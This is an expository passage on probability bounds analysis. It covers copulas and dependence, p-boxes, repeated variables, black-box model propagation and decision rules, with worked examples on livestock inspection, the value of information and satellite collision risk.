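A copula C is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. For two quantities X and Y, C(u, v) is the probability that X is in the lowest share u of its distribution and Y is in the lowest share v of its own. C(u, v) is uv if X and Y are independent, the smaller of u and v if they are perfectly dependent, and the larger of u + v − 1 and 0 if they are oppositely dependent. The last two are the upper and lower bounds on every copula of two quantities.

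A copula determines the joint mass of every pair of slices. If X's slice runs from level u₁ to u₂ and Y's from v₁ to v₂, the mass is

C(u₂, v₂) − C(u₁, v₂) − C(u₂, v₁) + C(u₁, v₁).

In the worked example, the mass of [5, 8] is C(0.5, 0.5). A Gaussian copula, which has the dependence pattern of a joint normal distribution, gives 1/3 for a correlation of 0.5, so the chance that A + B exceeds 6 is between 0 and 1/3. Iskandar uses the same approach for larger models. The choice of copula does not change the slices or their intervals.

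Choosing one copula is as strong an assumption as choosing one distribution for an input, and knowing the correlation coefficient does not justify that choice. Ferson and colleagues consider two quantities that are each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. The chance that their sum is below 14 is about 12% if they are independent, but it can be as high as 40% if they are uncorrelated but not independent.

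Sometimes the analyst knows only the direction of the dependence, for example that large components tend to be heavy. One precise form of positive dependence is positive quadrant dependence, in which the two quantities are at least as likely to be small together as they would be if they were independent. The copula is then at least uv, which gives tighter bounds. For the two uniform quantities, the chance that the sum is at most 1 narrows from between 0 and 1 to between 0.25 and 0.75. The chance that it exceeds 1.8 barely changes, from at most 0.20 to at most 0.19. Knowing that the dependence is positive therefore helps least in the upper tail of a sum, where the risk often lies. A positive correlation, even one of 0.999, does not guarantee positive quadrant dependence.

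The dependence between two inputs usually does not matter when one of them is only an interval. The interval is a single slice with all the mass, so each combination has the same mass as the other input's slice.

### A sum of four quantities

In *Whereof one cannot speak*, Ferson and colleagues add four independent quantities described in different ways. The first three columns of the table show the paper's inputs and the range of possible means for each.

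| Quantity | What is known | Possible mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lognormal, mean 0.5 to 0.6, standard deviation 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| B | Range 0 to 0.4, single mode 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| C | Range 0 to 1, six measurements with a 95% Kolmogorov-Smirnov band | 0.21 to 0.88 |
| D | Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

The mean of A + B + C + D lies in [1.4, 2.3], and the sum itself ranges from about 0.5 to about 3. Because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, the table also shows how much each input adds to the width of the mean's interval. C accounts for about 0.67 of the total width of 0.97, so more measurements of C would help most. The band for C has only 95% confidence, so the final bounds are not rigorous. The upper end of the sum's range depends partly on where the software cuts off A, since a lognormal distribution has no maximum.

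For comparison, Ferson and colleagues repeated the sum with maximum-entropy inputs, which are single distributions chosen to add as little information as possible to the stated facts. This gave one curve inside the box. Extreme values could be much more probable than that curve implied, though they need not be. Ferson and colleagues thought the box surprisingly narrow for such loose inputs. Independence narrows it by making it unlikely that all four quantities are extreme at once. Still, a mean known only to within 0.9 may be too vague for a decision.

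### When a variable appears more than once

Suppose X is uniform from 0 to 1 and a formula contains X + X. If the software treats the two terms as independent, it calculates a 2% chance that the total exceeds 1.8. But both terms are the same number, so the total is 2X, which exceeds 1.8 whenever X exceeds 0.9. The true chance is therefore 10%.

In pure interval arithmetic, the same mistake only makes the answer too wide. *Towards Puffin* (Gray, De Angelis and Ferson, 2021) gives an example with a in [1, 2], b in [−1, 1] and c in [3, 4]. Calculating ab + ac gives [1, 10], because a can be 1 in one product and 2 in the other. The correct answer is [2, 10], which we get by calculating a(b + c) instead. With p-boxes, a wrong assumption of independence can make the answer too narrow, as it does for X + X.

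The best remedy is to rewrite the formula so that each uncertain variable appears once. The repetition can be hard to see in a program. If one line calculates c = a + b and the next calculates c/(1 − ab), both a and b appear twice in the combined formula, although neither line repeats a variable.

If the analyst cannot rewrite the expression, they can specify the dependence between the repeated terms. Perfect dependence gives the correct 10% for X + X, but it does not always work. If X is known only to lie in [0, 1], X − X under perfect dependence still gives [−1, 1] instead of 0, because the calculation does not use the fact that the two values are equal. The analyst can also make no assumption about dependence, which for X + X gives a chance between 0 and 20%, a wide range that contains the correct value.

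Another option is to evaluate several versions of the formula and keep only the region their results share. For example, the distance formula ut + ½at² contains the time t twice. Completing the square leaves one t but repeats the speed u and the acceleration a. If each version gives rigorous bounds, so does their intersection.

Software cannot always determine whether two uses of the same distribution refer to the same variable. Gray and colleagues point out that a line of code such as c = a might mean that c is the same quantity as a, or that c is another quantity with the same distribution. The analyst has to decide which meaning applies. For example, two bolts from one factory can have the same p-box for strength without being equally strong.

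### Black-box models

Many risk models are simulation programs whose inputs the analyst can change but whose internal arithmetic the analyst cannot follow. The analyst then slices all the inputs and forms cells, each combining one slice from every input. For each cell, an optimisation program searches for the smallest and largest output the model can produce. The interval between these outputs receives the cell's joint mass, and the analyst adds up the masses as before. Repeated variables cause no error, because each model run uses one value for each input.

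If the output always rises or always falls with each input, its extremes are at the corners of the cell, so the analyst needs to run the model only there. Otherwise, an extreme may lie away from the corners. For example, the sine function is 0 at both ends of the interval from 0 to π but reaches 1 in the middle. Missing an extreme, either by checking only the corners or by stopping a search at the wrong point, makes the output box too narrow.

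The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of inputs. As Iskandar notes, 20 inputs with five slices each need 5²⁰ cells, or about 95 trillion. Each cell needs one minimisation and one maximisation, so a computer that completed a million of these optimisations per second would take about six years. Dependence between inputs adds more computation. With a copula, calculating the mass of a single cell in 20 dimensions requires over a million copula values, one for each corner. With unknown dependence, the linear program has one unknown for every cell.

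Using fewer slices is a poor way to save time because it widens the resulting p-box. *Uncertainty propagation of p-boxes using sparse polynomial chaos expansions* tested three slices for each of seven inputs to a vibration model, which made 2,187 cells. The resulting p-box was much wider than a reference solution. Most of the excess width came from five inputs whose distributions were known precisely, because slicing had turned them into coarse p-boxes.

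Sampling reduces the computation by selecting cells at random. The analyst draws a probability level for each input, reads off the interval between the left and right bounds at that level, and finds the smallest and largest output over those intervals. The number of searches then depends on the accuracy required instead of multiplying with each added input. However, the result is an estimate and no longer a guaranteed enclosure. For example, a thousand independent draws have a 37% chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 outcome.

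The analyst must still search each entire interval, because drawing one random value from it would replace incertitude with a uniform distribution. Gray and colleagues give an example with five quantities known only to lie between 0 and 1. Treating them as uniform and independent gives a chance of about 0.00025 that their sum reaches 4.5, but the stated information allows any probability from 0 to 1.

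A surrogate model is a fast approximation, such as a polynomial, that the analyst fits to a limited number of runs of the full model. In the vibration example, a surrogate fitted to 300 runs, with a second pair of surrogates for the smallest and largest outputs, closely reproduced the reference bounds. Surrogates work less well when the input boxes have steps. In a test with two inputs of seven intervals each, the second pair needed 1,000 samples to reduce its error to about 5%. Searching all 49 cells directly would have avoided that error. Iskandar recommends widening the output box to include the surrogate's error, because otherwise the bounds may exclude the true distribution.

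Another common approach uses two nested loops. The outer loop selects possible distributions for the inputs, and the inner loop simulates the model under each one. A thousand repetitions of each loop require a million model runs, and the result covers only the distributions the outer loop selected. Luo, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation*, replace the nested loops with a single one. They give the poorly known inputs an artificial distribution, estimate the joint density of those inputs and the output, and divide by the artificial density to remove its effect. They can then search for the bounds without running a new simulation for each candidate distribution. The accuracy of the bounds depends on the accuracy of the density estimate.

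### Software

In 2021 Gray and colleagues listed probability bounds libraries for Python, MATLAB, R and Julia. They also presented Puffin, a prototype that translates an existing program into a version that calculates with intervals, distributions or p-boxes instead of fixed numbers. Research software can go years without updates, so anyone choosing a library should check when it was last released and whether it runs on current versions of the language.

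Users should also check what dependence a library assumes for a plain plus sign. Puffin makes no assumption unless the user specifies one, but other programs may assume independence. The examples above can test this. For A + B, the upper limit on the chance of exceeding 6 should be 0.25 under independence and 0.5 with unknown dependence. For X + X with X uniform from 0 to 1, a 2% chance of exceeding 1.8 means the program has treated one variable as two.

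## Deciding with the result, and when a single distribution is better

An output p-box gives intervals for the figures that decisions usually depend on. If A and B from the previous section are independent, the intervals [1, 3], [3, 5], [3, 6] and [5, 8] for their sum each have mass 0.25.

The chance of exceeding a limit lies between 1 minus the left bound and 1 minus the right bound at that limit. For a limit of 6, the chance is between 0 and 0.25, as found earlier. A decision maker who tolerates a chance of 0.3 can accept the risk whatever the true distribution is, but one who tolerates only 0.1 cannot tell from the box whether the risk is acceptable. The median, taken as the first value at which the CDF reaches 0.5, lies between 3 and 5.

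The mean of a quantity that lies between ℓ and u equals ℓ plus the area above its CDF from ℓ to u. A higher CDF leaves less area, so the left bound gives the lowest mean:

lowest mean = ℓ + ∫ [1 − F₊(x)] dx;

highest mean = ℓ + ∫ [1 − F₋(x)] dx,

with both integrals running from ℓ to u. For A + B, ℓ is 1 and the two areas are 2 and 4.5, so the mean lies between 3 and 5.5. The repair times showed that such limits can be wider than the original information justifies, and Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, makes the same point. An analyst who knows more about the means of the inputs should therefore calculate bounds on the output mean separately.

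### Choosing between options

Suppose option A has an expected value in [2, 5] and option B has one in [3, 4], where higher values are better and both intervals are as tight as the available information allows.

Interval dominance rejects an option only if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. It rejects neither A nor B, because their intervals overlap. The rule uses only the intervals, so it also works when an option is a whole family of designs. *Eliminating Design Alternatives Based on Imprecise Information* (Rekuc, Aughenbaugh and colleagues, 2006) describes early engineering decisions of this kind, in which each option has a range of expected utilities.

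Maximality rejects an option if another one is better under every distribution in the credal set. It also keeps both A and B, because a distribution that gives A its lowest value, 2, gives B at least 3, and one that gives A its highest value, 5, gives B at most 4. But suppose B's interval were [3, 6] and B were always worth 1 more than A, because both depend on the same fuel price. Maximality would then reject A, while interval dominance would still keep both. To apply maximality, the analyst has to calculate the difference between the options within one model, because two separate output boxes do not show how the options' values vary together.

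Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin) selects the option with the highest guaranteed expected value. It selects B, which guarantees 3 where A guarantees 2, and the possibility that A is worth 5 does not affect the choice. The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of each option's two limits, and it selects A when the upper limit gets more than half the weight. Iskandar advises fixing the rule before seeing any results. Otherwise an analyst could pick whichever rule favours a preferred option.

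### The herd-inspection example

In June 2026 Iskandar applied p-boxes to a decision about imported livestock. An authority must choose how many animals in a herd to test before admitting it. Testing costs money, detecting a diseased animal means destroying the herd, and missing an infection can lead to an outbreak. The analysis has four uncertain inputs.

| Input | p-box analysis | Single-distribution analysis |
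|---|---|---|
| Infection probability | Range 0.0002 to 0.0032, median 0.0016 | Beta distribution with the same range and median |
| Outbreak cost, in millions | Range 5 to 20, mean 10 | Beta distribution with the same range and mean, standard deviation 2 |
| Chance that the test detects an infected animal | Beta distribution, mean 0.85 | The same |
| Chance that the test clears a healthy animal | Beta distribution, mean 0.90 | The same |

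Iskandar compared eleven assumptions about dependence. The table shows three of them, with losses in millions. Scenarios 4 and 10 both assume a strong negative correlation between the two measures of test accuracy.

| Scenario | Single-distribution median | p-box median | Chance of a loss above 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: all inputs independent | 1.43 | 0.31 to 2.91 | 0 to 0.477 |
| 4: test accuracy independent of infection and outbreak cost | 1.39 | 0.31 to 2.91 | 0 to 0.475 |
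| 10: as scenario 4, but with unknown dependence between the two pairs | 1.43 | 0.31 to 3.08 | 0 to 0.525 |

The p-box median spans a range of at least 2.5 million in all eleven scenarios, because the known facts constrain infection and cost so little. Up to half the probability could be at either end of the infection range, and up to two thirds at the bottom of the cost range or one third at the top. The single-distribution median stays between 1.38 and 1.45 million across the same scenarios, so an analyst who saw only those figures might think the answer was well established.

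Unknown dependence matters less here than those two inputs. It raises the upper limit on the chance of a large loss from 0.475 to 0.525, and part of the increase may come from dividing the test-accuracy distributions into intervals. Smaller differences between scenarios mean little because the calculation contains numerical error. One scenario with unknown dependence inside both pairs has an upper median of 2.97 million, below the 3.02 million of a scenario that specifies the dependence in one pair. Removing information cannot tighten rigorous bounds, so the error must be about 0.05 million.

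An authority that tolerates a 50% chance of losing more than 3 million could accept the risk in scenario 1, but in scenario 10 it could not be sure that the risk was within that limit. The calculation covers only testing 10 animals, so it does not show whether testing a different number would be better.

### What further information is worth

When a p-box doesn't show which option is best, the analyst can ask what further information would be worth. The expected value of perfect information is the expected result of choosing after learning the uncertain quantities, minus the expected result of the best choice now.

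In July 2026 Iskandar calculated this value for a choice between standard care and a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Under one reference distribution, it was £329 per patient. Iskandar then combined different sources for the treatment effect, the baseline risk and hospital mortality into twelve distributions, and allowed every weighted average of them. The value ranged from £84 to £514. If research is worthwhile only above £250 per patient, it is worthwhile under the reference distribution but not under some of the others. The preferred treatment also depends on the distribution.

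The £514 comes from averaging two distributions. The treatments are equally good under that average, so learning the truth helps most. The highest value from any one of the twelve distributions is £349. The upper limit therefore depends on whether it makes sense to average rival sources, which is doubtful if only one of them can be right.

### The case for a single distribution

The repair times discussed earlier range from 0 to 50 days, with a mean of 10. The maximum entropy distribution for them is an exponential curve cut off at 50 days, which spreads probability as evenly as the range and mean allow. It gives about a 5% chance that a repair takes more than 30 days, although any chance from 0 to 33% is consistent with the same facts.

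Supporters of maximum entropy claim only that this curve is the best summary of limited knowledge, not that repair times follow it. Ferson and colleagues agree that it is the best single-distribution summary, but reply that nobody has to use a single distribution now that methods exist for calculating with bounds. Their reply is strong when the decision depends on the tail, but irrelevant if each day of repair costs the same amount, because the expected cost then depends only on the mean, which is 10 days under every distribution that fits.

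Bayesians defend single distributions more broadly. They treat probability as a person's degree of belief, so it applies to one-off events and can reflect unrecorded experience. An interviewer can ask an expert for a few percentiles, fit a distribution, show the expert what it implies and revise it. Bayes' rule then updates the distribution as new data arrive. Bounds can be much harder to narrow with new data. A credal set that contains every possible prior distribution stays almost as vague after a thousand observations as it was before, because some of its priors are so extreme that the data barely change them.

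Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, answers that an analyst's beliefs, as distinct from the evidence behind them, have no place in decisions about public health. Ferson admits that this argument assumes probabilities are frequencies, a view that most probability theorists had abandoned. The argument is reasonable when a regulator imposes a risk on other people, who may not share the analyst's beliefs, but weaker when a company risks its own money. The case for p-boxes does not depend on this argument, since Walley's betting prices also justify bounds on beliefs.

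Another argument for a single distribution is that people must eventually act. *Efficient Representation and Reduction of Extreme Uncertainty in Environmentally Benign Design* (Paredis, 2009) reports on a project that compared p-boxes with other methods for engineering design. P-boxes expressed most clearly what the designers did and did not know, but they often left several options, none of which beat the others. The team first used the Hurwicz rule to choose among them, although it can lead to irrational choices. The team later switched to single distributions, reasoning that designers always have to do something next and that doing nothing is also a choice.

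Paredis also acknowledges that a choice based on a single distribution is somewhat arbitrary in such cases. The more options a p-box leaves open, the more arbitrary the choice. As a compromise, Ferson and colleagues suggest that analysts who need a single distribution use bounds to check its quality.

Second-order Monte Carlo simulation is better than a p-box when there is good evidence that some parameter values are more likely than others. Suppose the strength of a part is normally distributed with a mean of 5.8. Records show that 90% of batches have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 10% have one of 1.5. The chance that a part's strength exceeds 8 is 1.4% in the first kind of batch and 7.1% in the second, or about 2% overall. A p-box built only from the range of standard deviations gives 1.4% to 7.1%, because it leaves out how common each kind of batch is.

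Ferson and colleagues concede that p-boxes cannot use this kind of information directly, but they object that second-order simulation is cumbersome, hard to interpret and liable to mix frequencies with beliefs. The last objection applies if the 90% is only someone's confidence in one of two theories, but not to the batches, whose weights are frequencies. A mixture of p-boxes could use the same weights.

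### Objections to the bounds

The most common complaint about p-boxes is that they are too wide to base a decision on. The width can show which input to study next, but that does not help someone who must decide today. If the box does not settle the question, the decision maker has to add a decision rule or an assumption, but this addition is visible, unlike the assumptions in a single distribution.

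Another complaint is that the bounds come from distributions nobody would believe. The 33% limit for long repairs, for example, comes from a distribution in which two thirds of repairs take no time. An analyst who finds this implausible can state why as an added assumption. As an earlier section showed, assuming a single peak at 10 days cuts the limit to 10%. If the analyst cannot defend any such assumption, the extreme distribution remains possible. A p-box does not rank the distributions inside it by likelihood, so its edges should not be read as the most likely outcomes or its middle as a best estimate.

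Errors in the model itself are more serious. Bounds that are rigorous for the inputs do not account for a wrong equation or a missing cause of failure. Ferson suggests that probability bounds analysis could cover a finite list of rival models, by taking the envelope of their results. The method cannot cover a model that nobody has thought of. A single distribution has the same weakness, but readers may be more likely to overlook it when an analyst describes bounds as guaranteed.

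### Comparative tests

We would learn more from testing whether bounds improve decisions than from these arguments. *A Comparison of Information Management using Imprecise Probabilities and Precise Bayesian Updating* (Aughenbaugh and Herrmann, 2008) comes close to such a test, although it uses sets of beta distributions instead of p-boxes. In its example, a system fails if component A fails, or if B and C both fail. An engineer can run up to 12 tests and must decide which components to test.

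In the precise version, the expected failure probabilities were 0.15 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.55 for C, which gave 0.22 for the system. In the imprecise version, they were 0.15 to 0.20 for A, 0.15 to 0.55 for B and 0.55 to 0.60 for C, which gave 0.22 to 0.46 for the system. The table shows the worst result each test plan could produce.

| Test plan | Variance, single prior | Variance, set of priors | Width of the range for the system's expected failure probability |
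|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tests of A | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.25 |
| 12 tests of B | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.15 |
| 6 tests of each | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.20 |

With a single prior, testing A looks slightly better than testing B, but with the set of priors, testing B is clearly better because the engineer knows least about B. If A passes all 12 tests, the system's expected failure probability lies between 0.15 and 0.40, a slightly wider range than before. If B passes all 12, the range shrinks to 0.16–0.28.

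Aughenbaugh and Herrmann also favour testing each component four times, but their figures for that plan appear to be wrong. They report a lowest expected failure probability of 0.112, while their stated inputs give 0.125. The figure of 0.112 matches another of their scenarios, in which C is more reliable.

The study shows that bounds can change which test looks most useful, but not that they lead to better decisions. It neither simulated true failure rates nor measured the results of any choice. The two versions also started from different knowledge, because the imprecise one included the possibility that B fails more than half the time, which the single prior made much less likely.

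In 2019, Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson used satellite tracking to make a sharper argument against single distributions, under the name "false confidence". Suppose two satellites collide if their centres pass within 10 metres of each other, and the best estimate is that the centres will meet exactly. If the tracking error in each of two directions is normal with standard deviation σ, the usual calculation gives a collision probability of 1 − exp(−10²/(2σ²)).

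| Tracking error σ | Calculated chance of collision |
|---|---|
| 10 metres | 39% |
| 100 metres | 0.5% |
| 1,000 metres | 0.005% |

Worse tracking makes the satellites look safer. If the operator moves a satellite only when the estimated chance of collision exceeds 0.01%, a tracking error of 1,000 metres means the operator will never move it, even when the satellites are on a collision course. Bounds on the miss distance would show that the data cannot rule out a collision.

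A Bayesian can reply that 0.005% may be right as a frequency, since most pairs of satellites that pass within a few kilometres of each other miss. Moving a satellite every time the data cannot exclude a collision would waste a lot of fuel. But the low figure shows only that collisions are rare among poorly tracked encounters, and an operator who takes it as tracking evidence that this encounter is safe may see no reason to get better data.

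### Criteria for choosing

*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, a guide for engineers, bases the choice of method on the type and amount of information and on the purpose of the analysis. A single distribution is usually enough if the decision depends only on a well-known mean, or if the loss from a wrong choice is small. A p-box is more useful if the decision depends on a tail probability, or if the analyst must show that a risk stays below a legal limit.

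A single distribution is also better when plenty of relevant data support its shape, or when the decision maker accepts an expert's judgement and needs one answer. The data must cover how the inputs depend on each other as well as each input separately. Ferson gives an example with two inputs whose lognormal distributions are known exactly. The chance that their product exceeds 14 is 6.5% if they are independent, but could be anything from 0 to 25% if their dependence is unknown.

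When it is unclear whether to use a p-box or a single distribution, the analyst can calculate both, starting with a rough p-box. If the whole interval for the deciding figure lies on one side of the limit, the choice is clear and the inputs don't need refining. If the interval crosses the limit, the analyst can find which input to investigate by replacing one input box at a time with a plausible single distribution and seeing which replacement puts the whole interval on one side. If there is no time to investigate that input, the analyst can use the single distribution for the decision and report the bounds next to it, along with the assumption on which the decision depends.
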